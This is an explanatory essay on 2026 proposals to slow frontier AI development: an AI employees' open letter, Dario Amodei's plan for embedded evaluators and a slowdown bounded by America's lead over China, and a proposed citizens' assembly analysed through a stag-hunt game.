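In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that developers may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outpace anyone's ability to control the systems. They said society may then need more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and they lack the means to slow down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

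This is a capability to build, and senior people from competing companies supported it. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Shengjia Zhao of Meta. The personal comments published with the letter show how much they left unsettled:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI wants the slowdown itself. He writes that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".
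- Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the effort will work only if it is international, and warns that doing it badly could make things worse.
- Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind wants tools to pace "the riskiest capabilities", so that society can still benefit from an "intelligence explosion".
- Christian Ryan of Anthropic, a foreign national, considers American support vital to "the liberties of the free world".
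- John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.

A letter demanding a six-month pause would probably have suited Gao, but Sutskever might have objected to its design and Sekhon to its breadth. The organisers let them postpone that argument by asking only for tools, but a government reading the letter doesn't learn which tool to build first or when to use it. Readers also can't tell from the number of signatures how many people a bolder letter would have lost, because nobody offered both versions to the same employees.

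Another reason Schulman gave for signing was to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. An employee may privately want the option of a slowdown but assume that colleagues at rival companies do not. Publishing the names, unlike publishing an unattributed summary, lets each signatory know what the others think and know that the others know it too.

Some critics suspect the signatories of wanting rules that would shut out competitors, or of exaggerating how powerful their products are. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that he signed because he agrees with the statement, and that the other signatories he knows are sincere. He is probably right about them, but a company can benefit from a policy that its employees sincerely support, and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.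 The signatories' motives matter less than whether the tools would restrain their employers.

### Amodei asks for a slowdown

Amodei (2026) asked for more on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Under his plan, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access and check whether the company follows its own rules. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Their governments would then try to coordinate with others, including China.

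Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI matched the promise within hours. The employees' letter had produced no such commitment. However, a chief executive, unlike an employee, can make promises for a company, so who was asking may explain the difference more than how much he asked for.

Amodei also set the condition that any slowdown among democratic countries must not exceed America's lead over China, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). If American developers are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. With a twelve-month lead, the slowdown could last two years. Because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China. His proposal is hard for Beijing to accept because this condition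 favours America, even though a slowdown by itself need not favour either country.

China's foreign ministry responded by warning against fearmongering and "vicious competition". President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as exaggerated, and the White House adviser David Sacks told the laboratories they were free to slow down on their own. Sacks did not address the employees' point in July that each company fears slowing down alone.

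In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. According to Scott's *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (2026), Bengio has since written an open letter asking workers at frontier AI companies to consider leaving. Giving up a job is better evidence of conviction than signing a letter, but if the most cautious employees leave, fewer people inside the companies will argue for restraint.

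### A citizens' assembly to set the pace

The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks neither the laboratories nor the two leading governments should decide how fast AI advances. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), her essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the laboratories and the two governments. Organisers of such assemblies select ordinary people at random, give them evidence and ask them to deliberate.

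She first explains why countries race, using a game called the "stag hunt". Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the stag but will settle for a hare if the others seem likely to desert. Suppose a government gains 4 if both it and its rival slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 3 if it races, whatever its rival does. It will slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same, because 0.75 × 4 = 3. A trusted witness who raised that estimate from 60% to 90% would change the government's decision.

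Landemore and Tang want a witness that all sides find credible. They argue that evaluators cannot reassure a rival government when the laboratories engage them and choose the thresholds they apply. But their argument assumes that a government values a shared slowdown more than racing ahead while its rival slows down, because the race might ruin everyone. A president who considers that danger exaggerated may value the lead more. The government would then do better by racing whatever its rival did, and no witness could help.

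The assembly's independence is also hard to achieve, because whoever frames the question and chooses the experts can influence the answer. A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had proposed starting with a worldwide consultation through products such as ChatGPT, because no government can reach so many people so quickly. People would then deliberate online, and national assemblies would feed into a global one, with the UN as its natural convener. This would be fast, but it would depend on the laboratories for the consultation and on governments for the assemblies.

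Landemore concedes much of this. She acknowledges that users of AI products do not represent humanity, and cites *The Economist*'s comparison of 25 models, whose answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in a survey of 88 countries. She would have several models draft the text and let people correct or replace it in the later rounds. She also accepts that the result would not bind anyone. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it would gain influence over decades. That timescale may suit a statement of what AI is for, but a decision about the pace of development would have to take effect much sooner.

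*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another objection, that an assembly can develop norms about safety and responsibility but is poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure. Explaining the failure to its members might also spread dangerous information, and an emergency may leave no time to deliberate. Setting the pace involves both norms and technical questions. Citizens could decide how much risk is acceptable and experts could judge whether a particular model exceeds it, but the two leading governments would then have to trust the experts as well as the assembly.

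The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the focus on temporary assemblies and recommends studying the lasting publics that democracies depend on. This matters for Landemore's plan because an assembly that disbands after giving its answer can't keep pressing the US or Chinese government to follow it.
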